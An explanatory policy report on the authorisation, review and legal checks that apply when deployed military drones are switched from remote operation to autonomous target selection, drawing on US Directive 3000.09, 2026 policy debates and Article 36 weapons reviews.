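# Switching deployed weapons from remote operation to autonomous mode: authorisation, records and review

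## What changes when a weapon is switched to autonomous mode?

Most armed drones are remotely operated. A distant operator watches the drone's video, picks out a target and orders the attack through a communications link. Some of these weapons also have an autonomous mode. Once a person activates it, the weapon searches an area with its own sensors and attacks whatever matches a stored description, and nobody chooses the particular vehicle or building it hits. In this report, "the switch" means changing a weapon already in the field from remote operation to autonomous mode. The authorising commander is the officer whose order permits the switch, and may be someone other than the operator who carries it out.

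Weapons that select their own targets have existed for decades. The landmine is the crudest example, and the Israeli Harpy, a drone that finds and destroys radar transmitters, dates from the early 1990s. Armed forces have been far less restrained with mines than with the more sophisticated weapons, which they have mostly used against missiles, aircraft and radars in places with few civilians. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Sari (2026) expects machine learning to extend the use of these weapons to more kinds of target and more places, because it lets computers recognise objects in less orderly surroundings.

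### The modes and their definitions

The United States publishes the most detailed definitions, in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". Selecting means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for attack, and engaging means attacking.

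A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The weapon may track candidates, point them out to the operator, time the shot and steer itself to the target, as long as the operator decides what to attack. A "fire-and-forget" missile that nobody steers after launch is semi-autonomous because a person picked its target first. A group of targets must be a particular one, such as one formation of tanks or one flotilla. If the operator specifies only a class, such as tanks of a certain model, and the weapon attacks any member of that class, the weapon is selecting its own targets.

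An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable. Despite this supervision, the directive classifies it as a type of autonomous weapon.

Remote operation does not fit neatly on this scale. The directive's only term for it is "remotely operated platform", meaning a platform under the active control of an operator who is not aboard. This definition covers where the operator is but not who selects the target, and a remotely flown aircraft can carry semi-autonomous missiles. The important point for the switch is that under remote operation a person selects each target and orders each attack.

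The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect the victims of war, defines autonomous weapons almost as the Pentagon does. The ICRC (2026) describes them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) explains that sensor readings trigger the strike when they fit a "target profile", such as the shape, radar signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. The technology can be rudimentary, so the ICRC's definition includes mines, which the Pentagon's directive leaves out. Software that only navigates, or that only locks on to a target someone has already defined, does not make a weapon autonomous. A target lock, which keeps a drone on the target its operator has chosen even if the link fails, is therefore not autonomy under either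 definition.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a March 2026 briefing for the US Congress, records no agreed international definition. In September, states agreed on the basic elements of one, according to the magazine Outlook India. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update to the American text within 90 days, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The Pentagon had published no new version by early December, so the 2023 definitions are still the public ones.

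### In, on and out of the loop

Officials and journalists more often speak of a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and attacking. The Congressional Research Service matches this language to the directive's categories: a human is "in the loop" with a semi-autonomous weapon, "on the loop" with a supervised one and "out of the loop" with a fully autonomous one.

The phrases are useful shorthand, but the directive's glossary contains none of them, and states have no common legal definition of them. "On the loop" suggests that a weapon is only partly autonomous, whereas the Pentagon classes a supervised weapon as autonomous. "In the loop" doesn't specify which decision the person makes. When Bloomberg asked about a revision of US targeting doctrine in June 2026, a Pentagon official answered that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV's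 *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. That decision could be to approve an attack on one truck or to approve a search for trucks. The official also made a much more definite claim, that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

### One machine, several modes

Anduril, an American arms company, makes a drone called the Altius that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on whether to attack once the Altius has found a possible target. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 Just Security article, uses this example and concludes that whether a weapon is autonomous depends on the choice to let it act as well as on its technical ability. If the Altius's users stopped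 requiring that final call, the same drone with the same warhead would be an autonomous weapon.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select targets by itself, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that people intend to use only against targets a person has selected. A drone that can select targets but is under orders not to seems to fit both definitions. For approval before fielding, the Pentagon treats a weapon with both modes as autonomous, even if crews will mostly fly it by hand.

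After an attack, the hardware may not show which mode the weapon was in. A 2021 UN report described the use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, without a data link to an operator, against convoys and retreating fighters in Libya. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous, but its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator carries out its precision strikes.

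### Four routes to the switch

The simplest way to switch a weapon to autonomous mode is by an order during the mission. For example, while a crew is flying a drone remotely, the commander decides to let it search by itself, and the operator selects that mode on the control screen. The directive requires clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions, so a specific person should make this kind of switch at a specific moment.

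A crew can also program the switch before launch, for instance by having the drone start its own search once it has crossed a river. A Russian drone that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on July 6, 2026 may have worked in a similar way. According to Outlook India's summary, a New York Times investigation found that operators directed the drone towards the station and onboard software then picked the exact object to hit, apparently propane tanks. The finding rests on Ukrainian assessments and on a computer and software from the wreckage, and Russia has not publicly confirmed it. Such wreckage is better evidence of what a drone could do than of who set it to do so, or when.

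Sometimes a drone changes mode automatically when it loses the link to its operator, without anyone acting at that moment. Whether it becomes autonomous depends on what its software does next. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (a drone that circles over an area and then dives into its target), could keep pursuing a target after losing the link, but they remained semi-autonomous because the operator had already selected that target. If the software had started looking for a new target instead, the weapon would have become autonomous when no one could call it back.

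The last route is a software update. The Pentagon's testing rules refer to a weapon's "state transition matrix", which sets out the states it can move between. A drone might have three states: remote operation, target lock and autonomous search. In its first version, the matrix lists the move from remote operation to autonomous search as "impossible". An update can change that entry to "on the operator's command" or "whenever the link fails". It can also change what an existing state does, so that a target lock that used to stay on one truck switches to another when it loses the first. The drone looks the same from the outside after these changes, so the directive requires tests after an update to identify any new operating states, and a change to the matrix may mean testing the whole system again.

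An attack may stop being semi-autonomous even if the weapon does not change. Just Security describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. The attack is semi-autonomous at launch because the target is a specific group, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, it is hard to argue that a person selected the ones they hit, and the directive does not specify how tightly bound a group has to be.

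### The same road, twice

An invented example shows how the switch affects the people involved. A captain wants to stop ammunition trucks on six kilometres of road between a bridge and a quarry. The weapon is a loitering drone with one warhead and enough battery to fly over the road for 45 minutes.

Under remote operation, the drone arrives at 14:00. At 14:04 a tractor passes and the operator ignores it. At 14:10 an army truck comes off the bridge. The operator zooms in, sees ammunition crates under a loose cover and calls the captain, who checks that no friendly patrol is near. At 14:12 the truck pulls over and a bus stops beside it, so the operator waits. At 14:14 the bus drives off. At 14:15 the truck is alone on open road, the captain approves the attack, and a minute later the drone hits it. The operator could have steered the drone away until the last seconds.

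In autonomous mode, the work starts at 13:45, while the road is still empty. The captain and the operator choose a target profile: vehicles with the outline and engine heat of one model of army truck. They draw a box around the six kilometres and set a time window from 14:00 to 14:40. The captain asks what traffic the road usually carries, whether anyone else drives that model, and where friendly patrols will be for the next hour. The operator activates the mode at 14:00.

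At 14:04 the tractor passes and does not match the target profile. At 14:10 the army truck comes off the bridge. If the drone is at that end of its circuit, it strikes at 14:11, sooner than the crew did and before the bus arrives. If it is further away, it may reach the truck at 14:13, when the bus is alongside. But at 14:09 another truck of the same model, which a village cooperative bought second-hand and uses to carry flour, turns out of a side road by the quarry. The drone may strike that truck instead and never reach the army truck.

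The captain still judges the target, but at 13:45 instead of 14:15 as under remote operation, and also has to check for friendly patrols at 13:45. Both the judgement and the check have to hold for everything that may drive past until 14:40. The captain now has to ask whether vehicles that look like this, on this road, in this period, are likely to be carrying ammunition, rather than whether this particular truck is. Nothing replaces the decision to wait for the bus unless the designers wrote a rule for it.

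Sari describes the same division of labour in general terms: the operator sets a category and the system finds a specific instance of it. Sari argues that target selection is therefore never fully automated, because a human chooses the category. The ICRC stresses that users no longer choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will trigger the strike, or precisely when and where it will happen. Both descriptions fit the road example, since the captain chose trucks as the category but did not choose the flour truck.

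The captain could leave far less to chance by setting tighter limits, such as a box of 200 metres around the bridge, active for five minutes, though the weapon would also catch fewer ammunition trucks. An operator supervising through a working video link could also break off the dive, given a few seconds to notice the bus at 14:13. The operator would then be vetoing a choice that the machine had made from the profile.

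### Why forces want the switch, and why it worries others

The main reason to switch a weapon to autonomous mode is that radio links fail. CSIS calls the link a "tether" and says jamming, terrain, distance and the curvature of the Earth can cut it. A drone that resists jamming is not necessarily an autonomous weapon, since it can navigate without satellite signals and still wait for a person to approve the target. But that approval has to travel over the link, so a force that expects to lose the link has to let the operator choose the target beforehand or let the weapon choose.

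People are also scarce. According to CSIS, one small piloted drone needs three to six people to hit one target, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer for the payload and a commander. NDTV reports that the revised US targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, includes a prediction that faster warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The US government has also argued, in a 2018 paper cited by the Congressional Research Service, that automated targeting can be more accurate and put fewer civilians at risk. The 14:11 strike on the road shows, on a small scale, how that could be true.

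Critics object that civilians can enter an area after a weapon is activated, and that an enemy can use decoys or hack the software. The ICRC also warns that autonomous attacks can happen too fast for people to control and can escalate a conflict unpredictably. According to its position paper, nearly all autonomous weapons now in use, apart from mines, have a human supervisor, many are fixed in place, and forces generally aim them at targets such as missiles and radars. A drone that searches a public road for trucks after losing its link to the operator has none of these restraints. The ICRC wants new binding rules for such weapons, while the United States does not support a ban.

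However that dispute turns out, a force that owns a drone like the captain's has to settle who may permit the switch, who can stop the weapon once it is searching by itself, and who can check afterwards what the captain knew and decided at 13:45.

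## Who must approve an autonomous mode before the weapon is fielded?

Many American weapons with an autonomous mode need approval from a few of the Pentagon's most senior officials before the military can field them. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires these officials to make that decision twice. Their review is in addition to the tests, safety checks and legal checks that other weapons also go through.

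### Two rounds of approval

Three officials must give approval before "formal development", when a project leaves the research stage and becomes a programme to build a weapon: the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior officer in the armed forces. Three officials must also approve before fielding, but the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment, whose office oversees buying and maintaining equipment, replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

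Laboratory work and field experiments need neither approval. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office that receives the requests, told reporters this in January 2023, according to the trade publication Breaking Defense. But the directive's definition of fielding includes prototypes in operational use, so a drone labelled experimental still needs the review if a unit is going to use it in war.

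Before development, the officials look mainly at designs and plans. They must verify, for example, that the weapon will finish its attacks within the area and time its users intend, or else stop or ask for further instructions, and that its way of choosing targets accounts for the risk to everything other than the target. Before fielding, they require evidence that testers have tried the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who interferes with it, and have shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves. The programme also needs a way to notice changes in surroundings, data or use that could make the weapon fail, and lawyers must have completed their review.

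These officials would want to know whether the drone from the road example stays inside its box, whether it stops searching at 14:40 and how it handles civilian trucks of the same model. Their approval would not cover the choice of road, the time or the attack itself.

In both rounds the officials must also be satisfied that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government called the term flexible because the right level of judgement varies with the weapon and the circumstances. The phrase does not mean that a person must control the weapon by hand.

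The directive does not require a human operator to be in the loop, although officials sometimes say it does. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, from June 2026, a Defense Department official claims that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The defence website War on the Rocks has complained that Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders often cite a requirement that doesn't exist.

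The British defence ministry's rules on dependable AI, Joint Service Publication 936, call for "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site. Wider British doctrine refers to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement", and NATO's principles to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". A drone programme could not tell from these phrases whose approval it needs. The American standard is no more precise, but the directive names the people who must apply it.

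### The exemptions

A weapon avoids the senior review if its intended use fits one of four descriptions:

- It is semi-autonomous and has no mode in which anyone intends it to act autonomously.
- It is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon that defends a base with people on it, or a crewed ship, vehicle or aircraft, against attacks that are very sudden or very numerous. It may select only objects as targets ("materiel", in the directive's language), not people.
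- It is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon that defends remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels on operations, again by attacking only objects.
- It is an autonomous weapon that uses neither lethal nor kinetic force, and only against objects, for example by stopping an engine with radio waves.

The exemption for crewed ships and bases fits air defences such as the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot, which can pick targets and fire by themselves when missiles arrive faster than a crew can handle. The 2012 version of the directive already exempted such defences, and the 2023 version also exempts networked defences, where the weapon is away from the base it protects.

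The exemption for uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that much depended on the word "defending", since almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending the drone. He imagined a robot dog that carries supplies, has an autonomous cannon for self-defence and wanders near an enemy tank formation. The dog could open fire without anyone having sought senior approval, as long as it aimed at tanks rather than people, even though tanks usually have people inside. The exemption does require an operator who can stop the cannon.

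An exempt weapon still needs approval through the Pentagon's ordinary purchasing system. The programme also has to document why the weapon is exempt, once before development and once before fielding, but no one in the senior review has to agree.

### Advice and waivers

An armed service that is unsure whether its weapon needs the review can ask the Autonomous Weapon System Working Group, which the Pentagon set up in 2023. The group also helps the senior officials prepare their decisions. Its members come from the offices of the three under secretaries, the Pentagon's general counsel, its AI chief, its director of operational testing and the Joint Staff.

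People who want more autonomous weapons and people who want fewer agreed that this would make approval easier to get. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security told Breaking Defense that the 2012 directive ordered a review without explaining how to start one or who to talk to. Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots objected that the directive "facilitates" autonomous weapons and is "not a policy of self-restraint". Horowitz himself said the directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon.

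In cases of "urgent military need", the Deputy Secretary of Defense, the Pentagon's second in command, can waive the senior review at the request of any of the four officials who take part in it. The directive doesn't define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts, and Human Rights Watch (2023) counted the waiver among the directive's "significant loopholes". Even with a waiver under this provision, the armed service must still test the weapon and review its legality, because other parts of the directive require it to do so.

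The defence act for fiscal year 2026 added a requirement that the Pentagon notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last, but it can arrive after troops have started using the weapon.

### A strike drone and a ship's gun

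Several provisions prevent a force from buying a remotely operated weapon and later making it autonomous without review. Weapons with both modes need the senior review, as do non-autonomous weapons modified to become autonomous. An approved autonomous weapon needs both approvals again if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside what the officials approved. Combatant commanders, the senior officers who run US operations in a region or field of warfare, must ensure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon outside the exemptions without specific approval.

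Suppose a squadron flies a strike drone by remote operation, and its operators select every target. The manufacturer offers a software update that lets the drone search an area for rocket launchers and attack the ones it finds. The update makes the drone an autonomous weapon with two modes, so it no longer qualifies as purely semi-autonomous. Hunting launchers is not defending a base, a ship or another drone, at least in the ordinary sense of "defending", and the missiles are lethal. The update therefore needs the senior review. Neither the squadron's commander nor the combatant commander can install it in the field on their own authority.

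It is harder to tell when the review before development is due than when fielding occurs. Formal development begins at a fixed milestone for major programmes and after a preliminary design review for others, but a small software update may have neither. Fielding occurs when the squadron receives the update for operational use, whatever administrative process the update went through.

Whether an update needs senior review depends on what it changes. If this one only added a target lock, the drone would remain semi-autonomous and would need no senior review. If the officials had already approved the search for launchers and the manufacturer then added small boats to the list of targets, someone would have to decide whether the new targets differ "substantially" from the old ones. The directive gives no measure for that. The service can ask the working group, but it will do so only if the programme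 suspects a problem.

Whether a weapon is exempt depends little on its hardware. For example, a crewed warship may have a radar-guided gun that, in automatic mode, shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor watches and can stop it. The gun selects and destroys its own targets, but it is exempt because it defends a crewed ship against a sudden attack and fires at objects rather than people. If the Navy moves the gun to an uncrewed vessel, the exemption for uncrewed vessels applies instead, and that exemption doesn't require the attack to be sudden.

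If the warship's commander wants to use the automatic mode against trucks on a coastal road, no exemption applies. The combatant commander must forbid it unless the senior officials have approved such a use, even though the weapon's hardware and software are unchanged. The requirement is less clear for an attack by speedboats full of armed men, because the directive does not explain how to treat a target that includes both materiel and people.

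### Weapons that only orders hold back

Some weapons can already act fully autonomously, but forces field them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone", according to Just Security. The Altius drone, whose operators reportedly make the final decision on each attack, may be one of them. Being able to act autonomously does not by itself trigger the senior review, because the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on what people intend the weapon to do.

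A programme manager could therefore argue that the drone is exempt, even though its software could find and attack a truck without help, because the manual requires an operator to approve each attack, crews are trained only to work that way, and nobody plans to drop the rule. This argument is fairly good if the crew cannot make the drone act without approval, but poor if the control screen offers an autonomous search that the manual merely tells crews not to select. Somebody included that option for a purpose, and the directive expressly requires weapons with both modes to go to the senior officials.

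The rule for combatant commanders closes part of the gap, because a commander who stops requiring an operator to approve each target is using the drone outside the exemptions and needs approval first. But by then the drones are in the field, the enemy may be jamming their links, and the only barrier is an order that the commander's own staff has to recognise and enforce. Testers may also have tried the drone only with an operator approving every target, whereas the senior officials would have asked before fielding how well it chooses targets on its own.

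A software lock that crews cannot remove would be a firmer barrier to the use of unapproved autonomous functions. The directive requires protection against tampering in proportion to the danger, but does not specifically require such a lock.

Outsiders can't tell how many American weapons are in this position. Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the United States does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and knows of no report to the contrary. The Pentagon has not said so directly.

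### Has any weapon gone through the review?

In March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Breaking Defense suggested that either no proposed weapon had been both autonomous and lethal enough to need the review, or the Deputy Secretary had granted waivers. Another possibility is that programmes had classified weapons capable of autonomous attack as semi-autonomous because operators would approve each attack.

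Since the 2023 revision, the Pentagon has stopped giving such clear answers. The best evidence of any activity is in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), where a senior official says of the process, "We have started that", and adds that the details are not unclassified. This suggests that some weapon had entered the review by August 2023, though the official may have meant the new procedures in general. It doesn't show that any weapon passed. A month later, a spokesperson refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* still described the department as "largely unforthcoming".

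A survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, gives some indirect evidence of how carefully the Pentagon follows its own rules on AI. The office surveyed officials responsible for ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Some of the ten identify targets, while others do things such as process surveillance. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's 2021 principles for responsible AI. The division that helps teach those principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

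Ten projects is a small sample, some were at an early stage, and the 2021 principles are guidance rather than binding rules. The answers on monitoring are still worrying, because the senior officials must verify that there is a working monitoring regime before they approve an autonomous weapon for fielding.

### The rewrite of 2026

The update to the directive that President Trump ordered on June 5 was due by September 3, and the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also requires a review of the directive every year. No new version is public, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon is late or has issued new rules without publishing them. Some of the policy may stay secret, since the memorandum provides for a classified annex. Congress should learn of any change to the directive before the public does, because the law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence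 committees within 30 days and explain the change.

The memorandum gives few details of what the new text should contain. It calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, under a general policy of "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" while keeping AI reliable and controllable. It does not mention the senior review, which the Pentagon could keep, shorten or abolish.

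Some critics think the Pentagon had already loosened its rules. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that a January memo on AI from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate human judgement. The claim is uncertain, because three weeks after it was published, the Congressional Research Service still described the requirement as current policy.

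Supporters of faster fielding point to what rivals are doing. The White House blames "undue bureaucracy" under earlier presidents for slowing the military's adoption of AI while competitors kept deploying theirs. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, told NOTUS that new inventions can make a policy on this technology outdated within six months, and that the United States must be able to respond to whatever its adversaries bring to the battlefield.

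Hegseth took this reasoning further in a September 28 memo on defences against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Lawyers should finish reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. If tests indicate low or manageable risk, troops can receive the weapon under interim approval while the paperwork continues.

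This argument is strong for a base that expects a drone attack tonight, because its soldiers are in danger while they wait for their gun to be approved. But supervised guns that shoot down drones would often be exempt from the senior review anyway. The argument is weaker for a drone that hunts trucks on a public road, where a mistake may well kill people who had no part in weighing the risks.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, objected to the rewrite a week after the president ordered it. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that a hurried update could weaken testing and human judgement and lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths. He also argued that American forces rely on other countries for bases and airspace access, which a country might withdraw after an autonomous weapon killed its citizens. An adversary would then have a reason to trick a hastily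 fielded weapon into killing that country's citizens. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this danger and whether its autonomous warfare group had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 update, is less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusts the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons, though he would like Congress to write the central role of human decisions into law.

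The senior review's known history gives neither camp much support. If no weapon had needed the review by 2019, it can't have delayed many weapons or stopped many bad ones in its first six years. It may have discouraged programmes from proposing autonomous weapons, but nobody has published evidence of that.

The rewrite could also change what counts as a weapon. CSIS argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. This would matter for the switch to autonomous mode because a command network could take over choosing targets for a fleet of drones without any change to the drones since officials last reviewed them.

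### What Congress may put into law

Only the Pentagon's own orders require the senior review, and the Pentagon can change them. Two versions of the defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2027 deal with this differently. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the text the Senate Armed Services Committee approved on June 10 would write the existing review process into law. The text would also require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control; that the data and logic behind target selection be recorded; and that reports on failures and near misses be collected centrally.

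The Senate text largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, but the committee's Republican majority accepted it. Although it would impose checks on autonomous weapons, it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The version published by Senator Coons's office (2026) would apply the checks to weapons "being fielded" as well as those in development. Much of the work would fall to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the Pentagon had asked Congress to cut by two-thirds.

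On June 5, the House Armed Services Committee approved a less detailed text, which would require the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but would leave more of the decisions to the Pentagon. An amendment published by the committee (House Armed Services Committee, 2026) would let the Secretary of Defense waive a requirement on the operation of weapons only after telling Congress the reason, the scenario, the plan for monitoring the weapon and the measures against unintended harm. It is unclear whether the committee adopted the amendment.

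Congress had apparently not settled the final act by early December, and the fate of its provisions on autonomous weapons was still uncertain. Public debate had shifted to a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth proposed on September 30 to unite the military's scattered drone efforts. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants it to begin operating by October 1, 2027, with powers like those of an armed service. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes doubts about the plan in the House. The 2023 directive requires the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies to submit their autonomous weapons for senior review. If the new command gets the power to develop and buy its own autonomous weapons,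 the directive will have to be amended to include it.

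## Does an added autonomous mode need a new legal review?

A remotely operated drone that gains an autonomous mode through a software update will almost always need a new weapons legal review. A state carries out this review before it adopts or modifies a weapon, to check that its forces could use the weapon lawfully. Most states have a treaty duty to carry out legal reviews, whereas the Pentagon's senior review is an American policy. The law is less clear when engineers retrain a drone's recognition software, or when a force sends an approved drone somewhere new.

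### The duty to review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state to determine whether using any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law "in some or all circumstances". This duty applies from the first studies through development and purchase to adoption. A means of warfare is equipment, such as a targeting computer, that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. A method is the way a force uses its weapons, such as sending drones in swarms.

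The protocol has more than 170 parties, according to the international lawyer Buchan (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*. The United States and Israel are not among them, though both review new weapons. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. The ICRC argues that the duty also follows from the Geneva Conventions themselves, in which states promise to ensure respect for the law of armed conflict. Buchan accepts this in part, arguing that the promise requires a review before fielding, but not the earlier reviews that Article 36 demands or a check against other branches of international law.

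Policy leads to much the same result for an American drone. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review of every "intended acquisition, procurement, or modification" of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Even an update that only adds a target lock is a modification, so it needs a legal review. If the weapon needs the senior review, lawyers must complete a preliminary legal review before development and another legal review before fielding.

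A state that buys a drone abroad must review it for itself. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, Coupland and Herby, 2006), written for the ICRC, warns that the buyer cannot simply rely on the manufacturer's opinion or another government's review. The same reasoning applies when a foreign manufacturer sends its customers an update that adds a search mode.

Article 36 doesn't specify who carries out the review. Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden gave the job to committees, while Australia and the United States gave it to senior military lawyers who consult other experts. Buchan thinks even a battlefield commander could do it with a legal adviser, but doubts that the two of them would know enough about a complex AI system or could reach the engineers who do. A captain who receives an update at the front is therefore badly placed to approve it.

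### A review, step by step

Suppose a reviewer receives the loitering drone from the road example, with a new mode that searches for army trucks. The reviewer first asks whether any treaty or customary rule specifically prohibits the weapon itself. Such rules prohibit poison and blinding lasers, for instance, but not drones with ordinary explosive warheads, and no treaty yet bans autonomous weapons as such.

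The reviewer next considers the weapon's normal or expected use. The reviewer need not foresee every possible misuse, since a soldier can misuse almost any weapon. But if the drone is meant to search public roads, civilian traffic is part of its normal use, and the manufacturer can't dismiss a strike on a flour truck as misuse.

The reviewer then checks this use and its effects against the general rules. A weapon must not cause unnecessary suffering, and forces must be able to aim it at a specific military target and limit its effects. The medical evidence about the warhead still holds after the update because the warhead is the same, but the reviewer has to look again at what it is likely to hit.

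*Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) distinguishes autonomous weapons that would be unlawful in themselves from those that are unlawful only when misused. A drone that could not tell an army truck from a bus in any setting would probably be unlawful in itself. If it could tell them apart on a military supply road but not in a town on market day, the reviewer could approve it with conditions.

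Lawand and colleagues want the military to write such conditions into the weapon's rules of engagement or operating procedures. In Buchan's example, tests show that an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately when it drives fast over rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can turn these results into a checklist for commanders.

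A further test, the "Martens clause", is disputed. It refers to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Lawand and colleagues say reviewers should apply it where no other rule covers a weapon. Buchan sees it as an aid to interpreting other rules, and the United States denies that it prohibits any particular weapon. The disagreement matters most for weapons that select people as targets, because a reviewer who treated the clause as a separate test might reject them even if they were accurate.

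### When does a change make a weapon new?

Lawand and colleagues would review an existing weapon if a modification alters its function, and also any weapon modified after passing a review. Buchan would require a new review only if the change is "material". Software that defends a state's own computer networks would need one if it gained the ability to pursue attackers into their networks, but an AI drone made smaller and lighter to save fuel would not.

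An autonomous search mode meets either standard, because software, not a person, now chooses the truck. If the drone had this mode from the start and the lawyers reviewed it then, activating it doesn't create a new weapon, and the authorising commander only has to keep to the conditions of the approval.

A drone is harder to classify if it could always search by itself but came with orders that an operator must approve each target. If the lawyers assumed those orders would stand, they did not review the use that begins when a commander drops them. Lawand and colleagues point out that a weapon may pass a review when used in one manner and fail it when used in another. For a party to the protocol, dropping the orders may amount to a new method of warfare. Buchan limits "method" to the general way in which forces use a weapon, as opposed to the tactics of particular troops, so a brigade's standing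 practice would need a review but a single decision by one captain might not.

The American rule fits this case poorly. Dropping an order is not an acquisition, a procurement or, in the ordinary sense, a modification, and the United States reviews weapons and weapon systems rather than methods. Lawyers would probably review the drone again only because its new use required the senior review, which includes a legal review.

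Retraining the recognition software can be a large change or a small one. If engineers teach the drone to attack a second kind of vehicle, they have changed its function. If they only add pictures of the same truck in snow, the software may improve, but it can also become worse at something it used to do well. The engineers should at least repeat the tests the reviewer relied on. If the error rates have risen, or the software now makes different kinds of mistake, the old approval is based on evidence from a version that performed differently.

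Sending the drone to a new environment may take it outside the use that the lawyers approved, even though the drone itself hasn't changed. A drone reviewed for open farmland has no approval for a city. Buchan cites a 2023 expert meeting at which several participants wanted crews and their legal advisers to know the conditions under which reviewers had examined a weapon. The crews and advisers could then tell whether a move required another review or only ordinary legal advice about the operation.

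### Once, or throughout the weapon's service?

Buchan argues that states do not have to keep reviewing a weapon after they adopt it unless a material change occurs or their legal obligations change, for example through a new treaty on autonomous weapons. The wording of Article 36 supports this, since it covers "new" weapons and its list of stages ends with adoption. After that, commanders have their own legal duties in each attack. Military lawyers are also scarce, which is a practical reason to limit reviews. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions*, a memo on the Pentagon's legal services, describes the department's legal resources as "limited".

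Australia's defence department, by contrast, wants reviews of autonomous weapons to continue while they are in service, and some scholars agree. Unlike an artillery shell, which behaves much as it did when the lawyers approved it, software that keeps learning can develop behaviour that no tester has seen. An enemy can also invent a decoy after the review. On this view, an approval gradually loses its value even if nobody deliberately modifies the weapon.

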